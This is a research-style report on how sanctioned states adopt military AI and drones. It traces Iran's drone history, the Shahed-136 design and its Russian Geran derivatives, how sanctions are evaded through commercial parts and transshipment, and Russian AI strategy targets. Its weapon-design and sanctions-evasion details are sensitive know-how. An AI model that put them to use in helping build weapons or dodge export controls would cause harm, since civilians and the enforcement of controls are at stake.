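# How sanctioned and isolated states adopt military AI: Russia, Iran and North Korea

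## The states concerned, the controls on them, and what military AI needs

Military artificial intelligence is software, most of it trained on large sets of examples, that armed forces use to find targets, guide weapons, sort intelligence and plan operations. The United States and China lead the field, and both draw on very large civilian AI industries. Russia, Iran and North Korea have no civilian AI industry on that scale. The United States and its allies forbid the sale of the most powerful AI chips to all three, and the leading American companies do not offer their models there. All three governments still put AI into weapons or say that they do.

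Russia is the strongest of the three and has fought a full-scale war against Ukraine since February 2022. Israel and the United States attacked Iran in 2026, and Iran responded by striking its Gulf neighbours. The Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a force separate from the regular army, controls most of Iran's missiles and drones. North Korea is the poorest and most closed, and has tested nuclear weapons since 2006.

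### The measures against each state

Russia is under no UN sanctions because it holds a veto in the Security Council. The United States, the EU and their partners restrict it instead. US and EU sanctions began in 2014, after Russia seized Crimea, and the US Commerce Department added broad export controls on 24 February 2022, the day of the full invasion. The EU adopted its latest full package on 23 July 2026. According to *21st package of sanctions*, from the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, it froze the assets of 218 people and organisations, and 37 of the listings concern the production and supply of long-range drones. It also tightened export limits on 51 further entities, some of them in China, India, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. In October the EU listed almost 1,600 people and entities in Russia's arms industry, according to the EEAS's *EU adopts its largest-ever package of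 sanctions listings*. The Council of the EU's *Russia’s war of aggression against Ukraine* (2026) records 15 more listings on 25 November. Two days earlier the European Commission had proposed a 22nd package, which deals mainly with banks, energy and shipping, according to Xinhua's *European Commission proposes 22nd round of sanctions against Russia* (2026).

UN sanctions on Iran have lapsed and come back. SIPRI, the Stockholm institute that tracks the arms trade, dates the first to December 2006, when the Security Council restricted trade in goods with possible nuclear uses. The Council banned Iranian arms exports in March 2007 and the sale of most major weapons to Iran in June 2010. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, the arms restrictions ended in October 2020 and the limits on missile and drone technology in October 2023. The deal's "snapback" clause would restore the old sanctions unless the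 Council voted to keep them off. France, Germany and the United Kingdom invoked it in August 2025, and the vote to keep the sanctions off failed. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum*, the Secretariat's position is that the sanctions applied again from 27 September 2025. The UK government lists the restored measures as an embargo on conventional arms to and from Iran, a ban on goods that could help it build nuclear weapons or the means to deliver them, financial and trade restrictions, and sanctions on 121 named targets.

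Russia and China, two of Iran's most important suppliers, maintain that the snapback never took effect. On 17 September 2026 they vetoed a resolution to extend independent monitoring of the sanctions, although eleven of the fifteen Security Council members voted for it (Nichols 2026, *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*, Reuters). As of December 2026, the Secretariat and the Western powers consider UN sanctions on Iran to be in force, but no UN panel investigates breaches. The American trade embargo, in place since 1995, and the EU's own measures do not depend on that dispute.

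The UN Security Council passed ten resolutions on North Korea between 2006 and 2017, which the Small Arms Survey, a research centre in Geneva, considers the most complex set of restrictions the UN has placed on anyone. According to the Brussels institute GRIP, they require every state to block all arms and related materiel, and a 2016 resolution added a list of dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses) that could help make conventional weapons. The last of the ten, Resolution 2397, banned the sale of industrial machinery under customs headings that include computers and integrated circuits. The United States requires a licence to export nearly anything to North Korea except food and medicine.

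These resolutions have no end date. The UN amended its list of North Korean targets as recently as 13 November 2026, according to a notice reprinted in Mr. Sanctions' *Security Council 1718 Sanctions Committee Updates One Entry on Its Sanctions List* (2026). But enforcement has weakened. A Russian veto ended the UN's expert panel on North Korea in April 2024, and The Korea Times' *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'* (2026) describes its replacement, a Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team of eleven countries. The team includes the United States, South Korea and Japan but not China or Russia. Its September 2026 report, *The DPRK’s Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026), relies on information from those eleven governments and open sources, so its findings come from North Korea's opponents in a way the old panel's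 did not.

Belarus would be a weaker case because its record would mostly repeat Russia's. The EU extends its trade measures against Russia to Belarus, and the Belarusian arms industry largely serves Russia. Myanmar and Venezuela have faced Western restrictions but no UN arms embargo, and both rely mainly on foreign-designed drones.

### Sanctions and export controls

Sanctions are legal bans on trade or finance with a state, company or person. Export controls require a licence to sell listed goods or technology abroad, or forbid the sale. According to the Elcano Royal Institute's *Illicit technology transfers to countries of concern*, governments set up the multilateral control regimes of the 1970s to 1990s to reconcile trade with security, and only later used the regimes' lists of goods to enforce sanctions.

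The US embargo on Iran and US export controls can both apply to the same component. *Guidance to Industry on Iran’s UAV-Related Activities* (2023), from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs US export controls, illustrates this. A radio chip of a type common in Iranian drones may be so ordinary that it appears on no control list and an American firm can ship it to most of the world without a licence. The firm cannot legally ship it to Iran, because the embargo forbids Americans almost all trade with that country. In February 2023 the Bureau also began to require a licence for named categories of such ordinary parts bound for Iran, including certain engines, navigation equipment and electronics, even when no American takes part in the sale.

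The foreign direct product rule extends US export controls to some goods made in foreign factories. The version for Iran sets three conditions: the item belongs to a listed category, such as electronics or computers; its maker used certain US technology, software or production equipment; and it is going to Iran, or into certain equipment that is going there. If all three are met, the exporter needs US government permission, even for a chip that a foreign company made abroad and sold to another foreign company. A similar rule covers exports to Russia and Belarus. Because almost every advanced chip plant uses American design software or machines, the rule in principle covers most modern processors. A separate provision covers foreign goods re-exported to Iran if US-controlled content makes up at least a tenth of their value. Violations carry criminal penalties of up to 20 years in prison.

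These rules have little support outside the coalition that wrote them. The Elcano Royal Institute counts fewer than 40 states that are willing to apply measures beyond those of the Security Council, and nearly 150 that officially enforce only what the Council adopts, which is why Russia's veto there matters so much. A trader in one of those 150 countries who sells a processor to a Russian drone maker may break American law without breaking the law of his own country. The Elcano paper adds that many useful parts, such as chips designed for phones and laptops, are not on any control list. Evasion, much of it by transshipment (sending goods through a third country), relies on these two gaps.

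### What military AI consists of

Engineers train vehicle-recognition software, called a model, on thousands of images in which people have marked each tank and truck. Training adjusts the model's parameters, which are millions of numbers, until it marks vehicles correctly in new images. A small model for this job can be trained on a few ordinary graphics cards, while a leading language model needs tens of thousands of large data-centre chips for weeks or months.

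Running a trained model takes far less computing power than training it. A small vision model can run on an onboard module, a computer about the size of a bank card that fits inside a drone or robot. Nvidia's Jetson Orin is the best known, and the cheaper versions cost a few hundred dollars.

| Input | What it does | How tightly the controls restrict it |
|---|---|---|
| Data-centre chips | Train large models and run them on servers | Tightly. Few companies make them, each one is expensive, and US licence rules follow them abroad |
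| Onboard modules | Run a finished model inside the weapon | Loosely in practice. The bans apply, but distributors sell the modules worldwide for robots and cameras |
| Data | Supplies the examples for training | Hardly at all. A state at war films its own |
| Trained models | Do the recognising, translating or planning | Unevenly. US companies withhold their best models, while anyone can download an open-weight model |
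| Engineers | Train the models and fit them to weapons | Loosely. The UN limits scientific cooperation with North Korea, but no rule stops Russians or Iranians working at home |
| The weapon | Carries the module and the warhead | Tightly for complete weapons and missile technology, loosely for small engines, cameras and motors |

Much of the hardware in Iran's drones is ordinary. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, Iran sought microcontrollers, capacitors, radio transceivers, motion sensors and small piston engines for them. Governments have been slow to complete their lists of banned parts. The EU did not add drone servomotors, the small motors that move control surfaces, to its Russian ban until July 2026, when it also added drone launch and jamming equipment. The European Commission's *Questions and answers on the 21st package of sanctions against Russia* describes the change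 as removing inconsistencies with the rules the EU already had for Iran.

Partners fill much of the remaining gap. *U.S. Adversaries Deepening Defense-Industrial Integration, Dual-Use Technology Transfers* (2026), a US Army paper, cites an estimate by the head of Ukraine's Foreign Intelligence Service that Chinese suppliers provide 80 percent of the critical electronics in Russian drones. The figure comes from a party to the war and the paper does not test it, but it fits the paper's wider account of Russian industry's dependence on Chinese parts and machine tools. According to the same paper, North Korea takes components and know-how from almost anyone, so long as it keeps control of how it uses them. Iran's worst shortage was in planetary mixers, industrial machines for making solid rocket fuel, rather than in computing. Israeli strikes destroyed its mixers in October 2024, and in the paper's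 assessment Iran's own industry cannot replace them.

This suggests that the controls have the most effect on AI that runs in data centres, such as large language models and the bulk analysis of satellite images, and the least on the small vision models that steer drones.

### Who chooses the target

Weapons that carry such software differ in how much they leave to a person. Three degrees of human control cover most cases:

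- The operator steers. A pilot in video goggles flies a small drone into a truck and corrects its course until impact. If electronic warfare (jamming or deceiving radio links and satellite navigation) breaks the connection, the drone usually misses.
- The operator chooses and the weapon finishes. The pilot marks the truck on a screen from several hundred metres away. Machine vision, software that recognises and follows objects in camera images, then keeps the truck in view and steers the drone into it even if the link fails. This last stretch of flight is terminal guidance.
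- The weapon chooses. Israel's Harpy, a drone from the late 1980s, circles over an area and dives on a radar whose signal it picks up, although nobody selected that particular radar. A weapon that selects and attacks a target in this way is an autonomous weapon.

The Harpy does this without any trained model, so autonomy does not require AI. Long range does not imply autonomy either. Iran's basic Shahed, a one-way attack drone (it carries a warhead and destroys itself when it strikes), flies to a place that a person chose, using coordinates entered before launch, and cannot detect what is there.

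The hard cases fall between drones that attack a truck an operator has marked and drones that search freely for targets. If an operator sends a drone to hit any vehicle on a stretch of road, the software chooses the vehicle, so the drone is an autonomous weapon under the definition above. A program that draws a box around each truck and waits for the pilot to confirm needs only a modest code change to pass the box straight to the autopilot. An onboard module found in the wreckage therefore shows that the drone could have run vision software, but not whether a person approved the target. To settle that, investigators need the software itself, flight records or testimony.

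### What scholars expected

In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), Michael Horowitz sets out adoption-capacity theory, which argues that two factors decide who takes up a military innovation. The first is money, which depends on the price of each unit and whether a civilian market shares the expense of the underlying technology. The second is organisational change, since an armed force may have to retrain, promote different people and give up the tasks by which it defines itself. Aircraft carriers require a great deal of both, and few navies have mastered them. Suicide bombing costs almost nothing, yet Horowitz found that older militant groups with settled habits tended not to adopt it, while younger ones did. Applied to cheap drones with commercial modules, the theory implies that money will stop hardly anyone, and that the differences between Russia, Iran and North Korea should depend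 on their willingness to reorganise.

Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli are more sceptical that military technology spreads at all. *The Diffusion of Drone Warfare?* (2016) examined attack, surveillance and combat drones and pointed out that even Britain, France and Germany had struggled to build or field them. An advanced drone needs engines, sensors, secure data links and software that work together, as well as trained crews, communications and bases. In a later article on China's attempts to match American fighter aircraft, they argued that modern weapons have become harder to copy because much of the necessary knowledge comes from the experience of engineers and firms and is not contained in stolen blueprints. On this view, a state under embargo with a narrow industrial base should fall well short of matching advanced weapons.

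The two arguments conflict less than they appear to, because the Gillis were writing about sophisticated systems and most of the drones discussed here are crude. The Elcano paper describes the usual path of a state under sanctions: buy a commercial item, take it apart, and build a copy or derivative that performs worse but does a similar job. Such a copy fails the Gillis' test, which compares it with the best original, but it may be good enough for a commander who can send hundreds of them against a power station. Stronger evidence against the Gillis would be one of these states fielding large numbers of a difficult system, such as a drone that finds moving targets under jamming, without a foreign partner supplying the most difficult components. Horowitz's argument would be weakened if a force had the money and the parts, and had changed its organisation to use them, but still could not make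 the weapon work.

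## 1980s to 2023: Iran builds drones under embargo and passes them to Russia

### The war with Iraq

Iran's drone programme began as a substitute for aircraft it could no longer keep flying. Before the 1979 revolution, the shah had built his armed forces around American equipment such as F-14 fighters, M60 tanks and SuperCobra helicopters. Michael Rubin's *A Short History of the Iranian Drone Program* (2020) recounts that some of this equipment was still abroad during the revolution and that many Iranian pilots training overseas never went home. The new government could not buy spare parts from Western suppliers, and in September 1980 Iraq invaded. By 1984 the regular army was short of parts for its warplanes, so IRGC commanders decided to photograph the front with small, cheap drones, according to The New Arab's *How Iran launched and expanded its drone program*.

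Farzin Nadimi of the Washington Institute, an American think tank on the Middle East, writes that Iran at first owned only a few American target drones and that many countries restricted exports of dual-use goods to it. The first Iranian drones were radio-controlled model aircraft with shop-bought cameras. A slightly later type, the Talash, flew at 120 km/h for 45 minutes. Two drone families from the Iran–Iraq War, the Mohajer and the Ababil, continue today in much larger models. *Production and Proliferation* (2024), by the American threat-intelligence company Recorded Future, credits Qods Aviation Industries with the Mohajer-1 and dates the Ababil-1, from the aircraft maker HESA, to 1986.

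Engineers also fixed simple rocket launchers under the wings of some early drones. The tests were disappointing and Iran did not use these drones in the war, but Nadimi notes that it kept working on drones that would themselves be the munition. Douglas Barrie of the International Institute for Strategic Studies thinks the first Ababil may already have been one. In The Iran Primer's *Overview*, he says drones appealed to Iran because both sides were losing crewed aircraft at a high rate, and a drone shot down over Iraqi lines cost Iran no more than a large model aeroplane.

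In 1989 the government put Qods and HESA under a new defence ministry. The IRGC's air arm kept a separate design house, Shahed Aviation Industries, near Isfahan, so Iran had two competing lines of development. Universities helped both. Sharif University in Tehran developed gyroscopic navigation devices that allowed flights of up to five hours, and radio relays later let operators control a drone 200 km away.

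### Copying bought and captured designs

Iran built much of its later fleet by reverse-engineering foreign products. Iran Watch's *Clipping Tehran's Wings* (2023) records the views of an expert panel that the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control, an American research group, convened in November 2022. The panel thought that Iran could sometimes copy a component after importing a small number of them once, though the copy might take years to perfect and still perform worse than the original. The Iranian company Mado makes the MD-550, a copy of the L550E engine that the German firm Limbach designed for ultralight aircraft. Tim Lister reported for CNN that Conflict Armament Research, a British group that examines captured weapons, found that Iran had illicitly acquired the German technology behind the MD-550 almost twenty years earlier. A jet engine in another Iranian drone appears to be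 a copy of a Czech model for sport aircraft.

In December 2011, Iran got a chance to copy a far more advanced drone when it recovered an RQ-170 Sentinel, an American stealth reconnaissance aircraft that had come down on its territory. By 2014 it claimed to have produced a full-sized copy, the Shahed-171, and several smaller versions. The Iran Watch panel judged the copy far less capable than the original, largely because Iran lacked the advanced components, materials and supporting infrastructure. Barrie was more sceptical, noting that making a model of similar shape falls far short of reproducing the aircraft's capabilities. All of Iran Watch's performance figures for this family of drones come from Iranian sources.

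The panel concluded that sanctions and export controls had made Iran's drone programme smaller and less capable. In early 2023 Iran did not seem to have fielded a satellite link for controlling drones from hundreds of miles away, although American Predators had carried one for decades. Its one-way attack drones lacked the high-resolution cameras of foreign rivals. Broad economic sanctions also cut the money available. The panel cited a US estimate that Iranian defence spending peaked at about $27 billion in 2012 and then fell sharply. Washington did not explicitly sanction the drone programme until October 2021, though it had sanctioned some of the large state firms that made drones years earlier over missile and nuclear work.

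### What outsiders believed before Abqaiq

From the 1980s to the 2000s, few people outside Iran saw its drones as a serious danger, according to the Baku Research Institute's *The History and Evolution of Iran's National Drone Program*. More generally, *The Diffusion of Drone Warfare?* (Gilli and Gilli, 2016) concluded that concerns about the spread of drone warfare appeared "significantly exaggerated". Iran's drones were also easy to dismiss because the country paraded new types every year and claimed abilities for them that nobody could check.

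Iran did not parade the weapon that changed this opinion. In *Russia's Iranian-Made UAVs*, published by the London defence institute RUSI, the Israeli missile-defence engineer Uzi Rubin traces its history. In December 2014 an Iranian news agency published a picture of a small delta-winged drone called the Touphan, which it said could fly for an hour and had a nose camera that sent live images until impact. Iran never showed the drone again.

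On 14 September 2019 drones and cruise missiles hit the Saudi oil plants at Abqaiq and Khurais. The Houthis, a Yemeni armed movement that Iran supports, claimed the attack, but Rubin regards it as Iran's own. Three days later the Heritage Foundation (2019), a conservative American think tank, put the loss at half of Saudi oil output and said the attack was a major demonstration of Iranian force if news reports of Iran's role were accurate. The wreckage the Saudi military then displayed included a delta-winged aircraft with a small rotary engine and a wooden propeller, labelled "Unknown Delta Wing UAV".

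It closely resembled the Touphan, but the drones had flown at least several hundred kilometres, and investigators found no optical sensor in the debris. If the Touphan was the ancestor, as Rubin suspects, Iran had removed the camera and turned a short-range weapon that needed an operator into a long-range one that did not. Abqaiq showed that a drone much simpler than American ones could do strategic damage.

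Israel's prime minister, Naftali Bennett, publicly named the Shahed-136 in September 2021. Iran displayed it in an exercise that December, launching it against targets that included a mock-up of an Israeli nuclear reactor. Rubin describes it as an enlarged version of the Abqaiq weapon, which analysts now call the Shahed-131. Bilousova, Zagrebelska and colleagues (2023), in *Foreign Components in Russian Military Drones*, thought the smaller drone might be the later design, but the 2019 wreckage supports Rubin's view that it came first.

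### Inside the Shahed-136

The Shahed-136 is 3.5 metres long, has a wingspan of 2.5 metres and weighs about 200 kg. Its triangular body consists of glass and carbon fibre around a honeycomb core, and Rubin thinks a competent amateur could build it. The MD-550 engine at the back produces about 50 horsepower and turns a two-bladed wooden propeller. The drone flies at up to 250 km/h and sounds like a lawnmower. Crews launch it from a tilting container on a truck. The container holds five drones, and a small rocket lifts each one into the air.

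The warhead sits in the nose. Published weights range from 30 to about 54 kg, partly because there are several types. The version Russia first received had a two-stage charge to break through armour before the main explosion. Conflict Armament Research took apart a Shahed-131 warhead in January 2023 and found that its makers had designed it to do the most damage to targets such as critical infrastructure.

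Rubin, like other outsiders working from wreckage, estimated the larger drone's range by scaling up from the smaller Shahed-131, which most analysts credit with 700 to 1,000 km. The larger drone's wingspan is 2.5 metres against 2.2, a ratio of 1.136. If the fuel is in the wings, its volume should grow with roughly the cube of that ratio, which gives nearly 50 percent more fuel. If the fuel is in the fuselage, the gain is about 35 percent. Rubin arrived at 1,350 to 1,500 km, enough to reach Israel from western Iran. Iran Watch now lists 2,500 km, but nobody has published a measured flight of that length. Such figures depend on warhead weight and fuel load.

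Cost estimates differ almost as widely. Rubin gives $20,000 to $30,000 per drone, while Bilousova and colleagues give about $50,000. Bilousova and colleagues put a typical Russian missile at $500,000 to $1 million, but Rubin puts the Russian Kh-101 cruise missile at about $13 million and the American Tomahawk at about $2 million. The drone is far cheaper on any of these figures, but it carries only about a tenth of a large cruise missile's warhead, and defenders shoot most of them down. If each drone costs $30,000 and 85 percent are lost on the way, each one that gets through costs $200,000. Ten that get through carry about as much explosive as one large cruise missile and cost about as much as one Tomahawk, so the savings per kilogram of explosive are smaller than the unit prices suggest. However, the attacker can hit ten separate points, and the defender has to fire at some 67 drones.

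Most of the electronics are ordinary commercial goods. An inspection cited by the Iran Watch panel found that American companies had made 82 percent of the parts examined from Shahed-131, Shahed-136 and Mohajer-6 drones recovered in Ukraine. That figure counts parts by the nationality of the brand, not by value, and does not establish who sold them to Iran. Many had probably passed through several distributors. Bilousova and colleagues traced 69 percent of 174 foreign components from the Shahed and two Russian drones to American-owned firms. Iran supplied the airframe and the copied engine, and assembled the parts into a working weapon.

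### Accuracy without AI

A power station does not move, and anyone can read its coordinates from a commercial satellite image. Before launch, the crew enters these coordinates and a series of intermediate points. In flight, a receiver calculates the drone's position from the arrival times of signals from several American GPS and Russian GLONASS satellites. Many times a second, the autopilot compares this position with the next point on the route and moves the control surfaces to steer toward it. When the drone reaches the last point, it dives.

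The error in a satellite position is usually a few metres and does not grow with distance, so a drone can be about as accurate after flying 1,000 km as after 10 km. Before satellite navigation, missiles needed expensive gyroscopes or radar maps of the ground for similar accuracy. After the United States stopped deliberately degrading the civilian GPS signal in 2000, a cheap receiver was enough.

An inertial unit keeps the drone navigating when it loses the satellite signal. Gyroscopes and accelerometers measure its turns and changes of speed, and software uses these measurements to estimate how far it has moved since its last satellite fix. Small errors accumulate, so a cheap unit can be kilometres out after an hour. It can hold the drone roughly on course through a jammed area but is not accurate enough to hit a particular building.

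None of these steps requires software that recognises objects. Rubin therefore classifies the weapon as a slow cruise missile, and the Open Source Munitions Portal's *Shahed-131 & -136 UAVs* describes both types as essentially guided missiles.

Jamming can push a drone of this design off its route, and a truck that leaves after launch is safe. In July 2021, however, a drone of the Abqaiq type hit a moving tanker, the *Mercer Street*, off the Gulf coast and killed two men, after earlier attempts had missed. Investigators again reported no sensor. Rubin calls the hit a mystery. He also describes a communication device on the Shahed-136 that can receive a new target position in flight, which might explain the hit. But Bilousova and colleagues found that the drones used in Ukraine flew without any remote control. The Shahed carried cameras and AI only later, during the war in Ukraine.

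### Russia takes over the design

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, it had no long-range drone of this kind in mass production. *From Shahed to Geran*, by the Washington-based Center for Strategic and International Studies, dates the first delivery of Shaheds to mid-August. On 13 September Ukrainian forces recovered one near Kupiansk. Bilousova and colleagues found that its Russian name, "Geran-2", was printed on film that peeled off easily. Iran at first denied supplying drones and later said it had sold some before the war.

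A Ukrainian military spokesman quoted by Rubin said that Russia had launched about 400 Shaheds by 30 November and that Ukraine had shot down 340 of them. Other Ukrainian claims at the time put the share shot down at 50 to 70 percent. Launches stopped for three weeks from 17 November. The spokesman believed the first shipment had run out, but the Russians may instead have been adapting drones made in a hot country for use in winter. Iran continued to send finished drones through 2022 and 2023, and by April 2024 the United States estimated that Iran had supplied more than 1,000 Shaheds and Mohajers, according to Defense News.

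About two months after the first wreckage appeared, a Russian delegation went to Iran to complete a $1.75 billion deal that would let Russia make the drones itself at Alabuga, a special economic zone in Tatarstan that it had set up in 2006 to attract Western companies. Iran, short of money after years of sanctions, handed over drawings, software and production technology. According to *Shaheds, Dollars, and Beijing*, a Ukrainian analysis by Frontelligence, Alabuga began with finished drones and sets of parts and moved to full production later. The contract goal was 6,000 drones by September 2025, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Russian Lancet-3 Kamikaze Drone Filled with Foreign Parts*.

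Conflict Armament Research found the first proof of Russian manufacture in drones that Ukraine shot down on 27 and 28 July 2023, less than a year after the first delivery and about eight months after the deal. Euromaidan Press reported in *Russia has likely started producing its domestic version of Shahed drones* (2023) that these drones contained parts from at least 22 companies in seven countries. Britain's defence ministry said the Russian factories still depended on Iranian components shipped across the Caspian Sea, according to Army Recognition.

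A second factory reduced that dependence faster. In 2023 the state-owned Kupol plant in Izhevsk began building its own version, also known as the Garpiya, while Alabuga's first drones were almost identical to the Iranian ones. CSIS reconstructed the changes from wreckage:

| Part | As Iran supplied it in 2022 | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Airframe | Fibreglass and carbon fibre with a honeycomb core | Foam core at Izhevsk from 2023; a new, stronger structure on the Geran-4 in 2026 |
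| Engine | Mado's copy of the Limbach | Two Chinese copies of the same Limbach at Izhevsk from 2023 |
| Satellite receiver | Iranian Nasir with four antenna elements | Russian Kometa with four elements in mid-2023; Chinese unit with eight by January 2025 and sixteen by March |
| Flight controller | Eight layers of circuit board | Russian board with four layers at Izhevsk from 2023 |
| Warhead | 54 kg, armour-piercing | 50 kg Russian fragmentation type from 2023; some types of about 90 kg later |

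Ukrainian jamming set the pace of Russia's upgrades to the Geran's antennas. An antenna with several elements can cancel interference from one fewer direction than it has elements, so four elements can cope with three jammers and eight with seven. Ukraine's interception rate rose from 77 percent in February 2024 to 97 percent that May. An apparent Russian technical report from later that year blamed a flaw in the layout of an eight-element Kometa antenna, although CSIS could not establish whether the Geran carried that unit. By January 2025, Gerans were flying with a Chinese-made antenna that used the circular layout the report recommended, and the next upgrade took two months.

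Changes to the basic shape took longer. Russia began using Iranian jet-powered Shahed-238s in January 2024, and a year later Ukrainian intelligence reported that Russia was setting up its own production line for them. The Russian version, the Geran-3, used a Chinese jet engine and reached about 480 km/h, but the original airframe was too weak for such speeds. Russia did not introduce the Geran-4 and Geran-5, which have new airframes, until 2026. That August, the Defence Intelligence of Ukraine (DIU), the military intelligence service, reported that Russia had stopped making the Geran-3.

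Russia has reduced its dependence on Iran much more than its dependence on imports. Data analyst Marcus Welsch, in *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XII*, cites a count of 294 foreign components in Alabuga's Gerans, of which 40 percent come from China and Taiwan and 34 percent from American companies. The Izhevsk version has 112, according to a Ukrainian official quoted in Euromaidan Press' *Russia uses three distinct turboprop Shahed drone variants*. Iranian drone parts were still arriving in August 2025, when Ukraine struck a ship in the Caspian that was due to deliver some.

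### Production and launches

Launch figures are easier to find than production figures. They come from Ukraine's air force or from analysts who use its reports. Later figures include unarmed decoys, which made up 38 percent of the drones launched in December 2025.

| Period | Drones launched | Who counted |
|---|---|---|
| September to November 2022 | about 400 | Ukraine's armed forces |
| From the start of the war to the end of 2023 | more than 3,700 | Ukraine, in Recorded Future |
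| 2024 | about 11,000 | Welsch |
| 2025 | about 54,700 | Welsch |
| April to July 2026 | 24,691 | Sum of monthly counts from the Konrad Adenauer Foundation |

Launches rose unevenly. Welsch's records show no month above 590 until the summer of 2024, so most of that year's launches came in its second half. CSIS's *Russia's Intense Air Campaign in October* describes a rate consistently above 1,000 a month from the start of 2024, which is hard to reconcile with his count. Both sources show launches rising, with a jump in 2025. By May 2025 Russia was making about 170 Shaheds and decoys a day, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia has launched nearly 50,000 Shahed drones against Ukraine during war* (2025). In July alone it launched 6,300, slightly more than Alabuga's original contract required over its whole term. United24, a Ukrainian state fundraising body, gives a 2025 total of more than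 100,000 drones, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Analysts record huge rise in Russian glide bomb, missile and drone strikes* (2025), but that total probably includes shorter-range types.

Even so, Russia missed its own target, which the DIU reported as about 79,700 long-range drones in 2025. Launches fell from August onwards, and Welsch attributes the drop to Ukrainian attacks on suppliers and on the Izhevsk plant. According to the monitor that the Konrad Adenauer Foundation publishes with partners, launches recovered in 2026 and reached 7,503 in May, the highest monthly figure of the war to that date, then fell to 4,861 in July. Horowitz and Kahn report in *First Ukraine, Now Iran* that Russia has advertised a goal of up to 1,000 Geran-2s a day, about four times the average rate of launches in May.

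### The record and the two theories

Iran and Russia used much the same method. Each started from a foreign design, removed or simplified what it could not easily make, bought the remaining parts on the commercial market and then built the weapon in large numbers. The method worked for some weapons and failed for others, which supports parts of both academic arguments about how military technology spreads.

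Iran held a complete RQ-170 for years and still could not reproduce what made it valuable, which is the difficulty the Gillis describe in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019). Their 2016 article also covered loitering munitions, which circle over an area until a target appears. With the Shahed, Iran reached Saudi Arabia and Israel by leaving out the sensor and the operator's link, the parts that make a loitering munition hard to build. This is consistent with the article's claim that such weapons are hard to build, but its conclusion that worries about the spread of drone warfare were exaggerated does not hold, because the simpler weapon has done the damage people feared.

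Horowitz's *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) argues that technology with a large commercial market should reach many armed forces quickly, while technology that comes mainly from defence research should be harder to copy. This fits the difference between the Shahed, which used engines from hobby aircraft and chips from ordinary distributors, and the RQ-170, which relied on stealth materials that are not sold commercially. But Iran's progress was slower than the argument suggests, taking about 35 years from model aircraft to the attack on Abqaiq.

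Organisation, which Horowitz emphasises, explains Russia's drone adoption better than money does. Russia had a far larger aerospace industry than Iran and could have afforded a similar drone long before 2022, but it ordered one only when the war demanded it. CSIS credits Russia's later speed to how it organised the work. Two factories developed rival versions, engineers heard directly from operators, and managers accepted that some drones sent to the front would be experimental. A Geran that Ukraine shot down on 15 October 2025 contained a receiver that workers had installed on 8 October.

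The Russian case is a weaker test of whether outsiders can copy a weapon, because Iran supplied the drawings, the first parts and advice. Engineers made the American copy, a drone called LUCAS, by reverse-engineering the Shahed-136 without such help. The Pentagon took it through procurement in eighteen months and first used it against Iran in 2026. The United States has the largest arms industry in the world, so its success is little evidence of what a poor state could manage alone, but the speed suggests that little in the design is hard to work out. The sensors and operator links that the Iran Watch panel found missing from Iran's one-way drones are a harder test for the Gillis' argument, because a drone needs at least one of them to hit a moving target.

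## 2014 to 2026: What Russian and Iranian plans say AI is for

Neither the Shahed nor the first Gerans needed AI, but by the time they flew over Ukraine, Russian officials had been promising military AI for years. Iran's leaders later made it a priority too. Speeches, strategies and journal articles from the two countries show what each state wants from the technology, but each kind of text is biased in a different way. Officials and firms learn from a president's speech what they must now appear to be working on. Ministries expect their superiors to judge them on the targets in a national strategy, so officials tend to pick targets that are easy to count. Officers who write for military journals are often frank about what does not work, because it helps them argue for new equipment. Companies at arms fairs describe what they hope someone will pay them to build. The best evidence would be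 the armament programme, which sets out what the forces will buy, but Russia keeps its programme secret.

### Putin's remark and the national strategy

In 2014 the Russian defence ministry launched a classified programme for military robots that was to run until 2025. Samuel Bendett calls it the main roadmap for robots in the air, on land and at sea in *The Role of AI in Russia’s Confrontation with the West* (2024), a study for the Washington think tank CNAS.

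AI became a public theme in Russia in September 2017, when Putin told schoolchildren that whoever led in it would "become the ruler of the world". According to FPRI (2022), an American foreign-policy institute, analysts often quote the remark to explain Russia's work on AI weapons. The remark is weak evidence of why Russia pursues them, because Putin gave no order and promised no money. *A Eurasian Paradigm of Intelligent Warfare* (Puranen and Kukkola, 2025) cites the researcher Julian Nocetti's view that Putin was responding to the AI plan China had just published.

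Two years later, the Kremlin's *Decree of the President of the Russian Federation* (2019) became the first document to impose obligations. In it, Putin approved a national AI strategy to 2030 and ordered the government to report to him on it every year and set money aside for it in each budget. The strategy was mainly civilian, and the military sums made public at the time were small. Colonel E. A. Glukhov, a military lawyer writing in 2022, cited a defence ministry contract for an AI system worth 387.8 million roubles, about $5 million. He also listed the ministry's planned AI research spending for 2020, 2021 and 2022, but the three amounts add up to almost exactly the value of the contract, so they are probably its yearly instalments. He put American military spending on AI at $2.5 billion for 2021. Secret Russian contracts may have narrowed the gap, but outsiders cannot say by how much.

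Putin updated the strategy in February 2024. According to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, the strategy's drafters name the United States and China as the leaders in AI and acknowledge Russia's limited access to advanced computing. They want Russian agencies and firms to apply methods that others have developed rather than compete in frontier research. A separate draft strategy covers unmanned aviation.

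| What officials count | Starting point | Target for 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity in Russia | 0.073 exaflop | 1 exaflop |
| AI specialists graduating each year | 3,048 (2022) | 15,500 |
| Companies' yearly investment in AI | 123 billion roubles | 850 billion roubles (about $11 billion) |
| Unmanned aircraft built each year (draft) | none stated | 130,000, rising to 350,000 by 2035 |

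An exaflop is a billion billion calculations a second. A chip can do far more rough calculations than exact ones in the same time, so the size of the target depends on the precision used. The starting value, about 0.0737 exaflop, matches the combined test scores of the seven Russian machines on the 2022 TOP500 list of supercomputers, which are tested with high-precision arithmetic. If officials set the target on the same basis, it equals roughly 25,000 of Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip from 2022. The largest American AI data centres hold hundreds of thousands of chips, many of them newer, so Russia would still be far behind after increasing its capacity nearly fourteenfold. The target covers both civilian and defence users, so the army's share is unknown.

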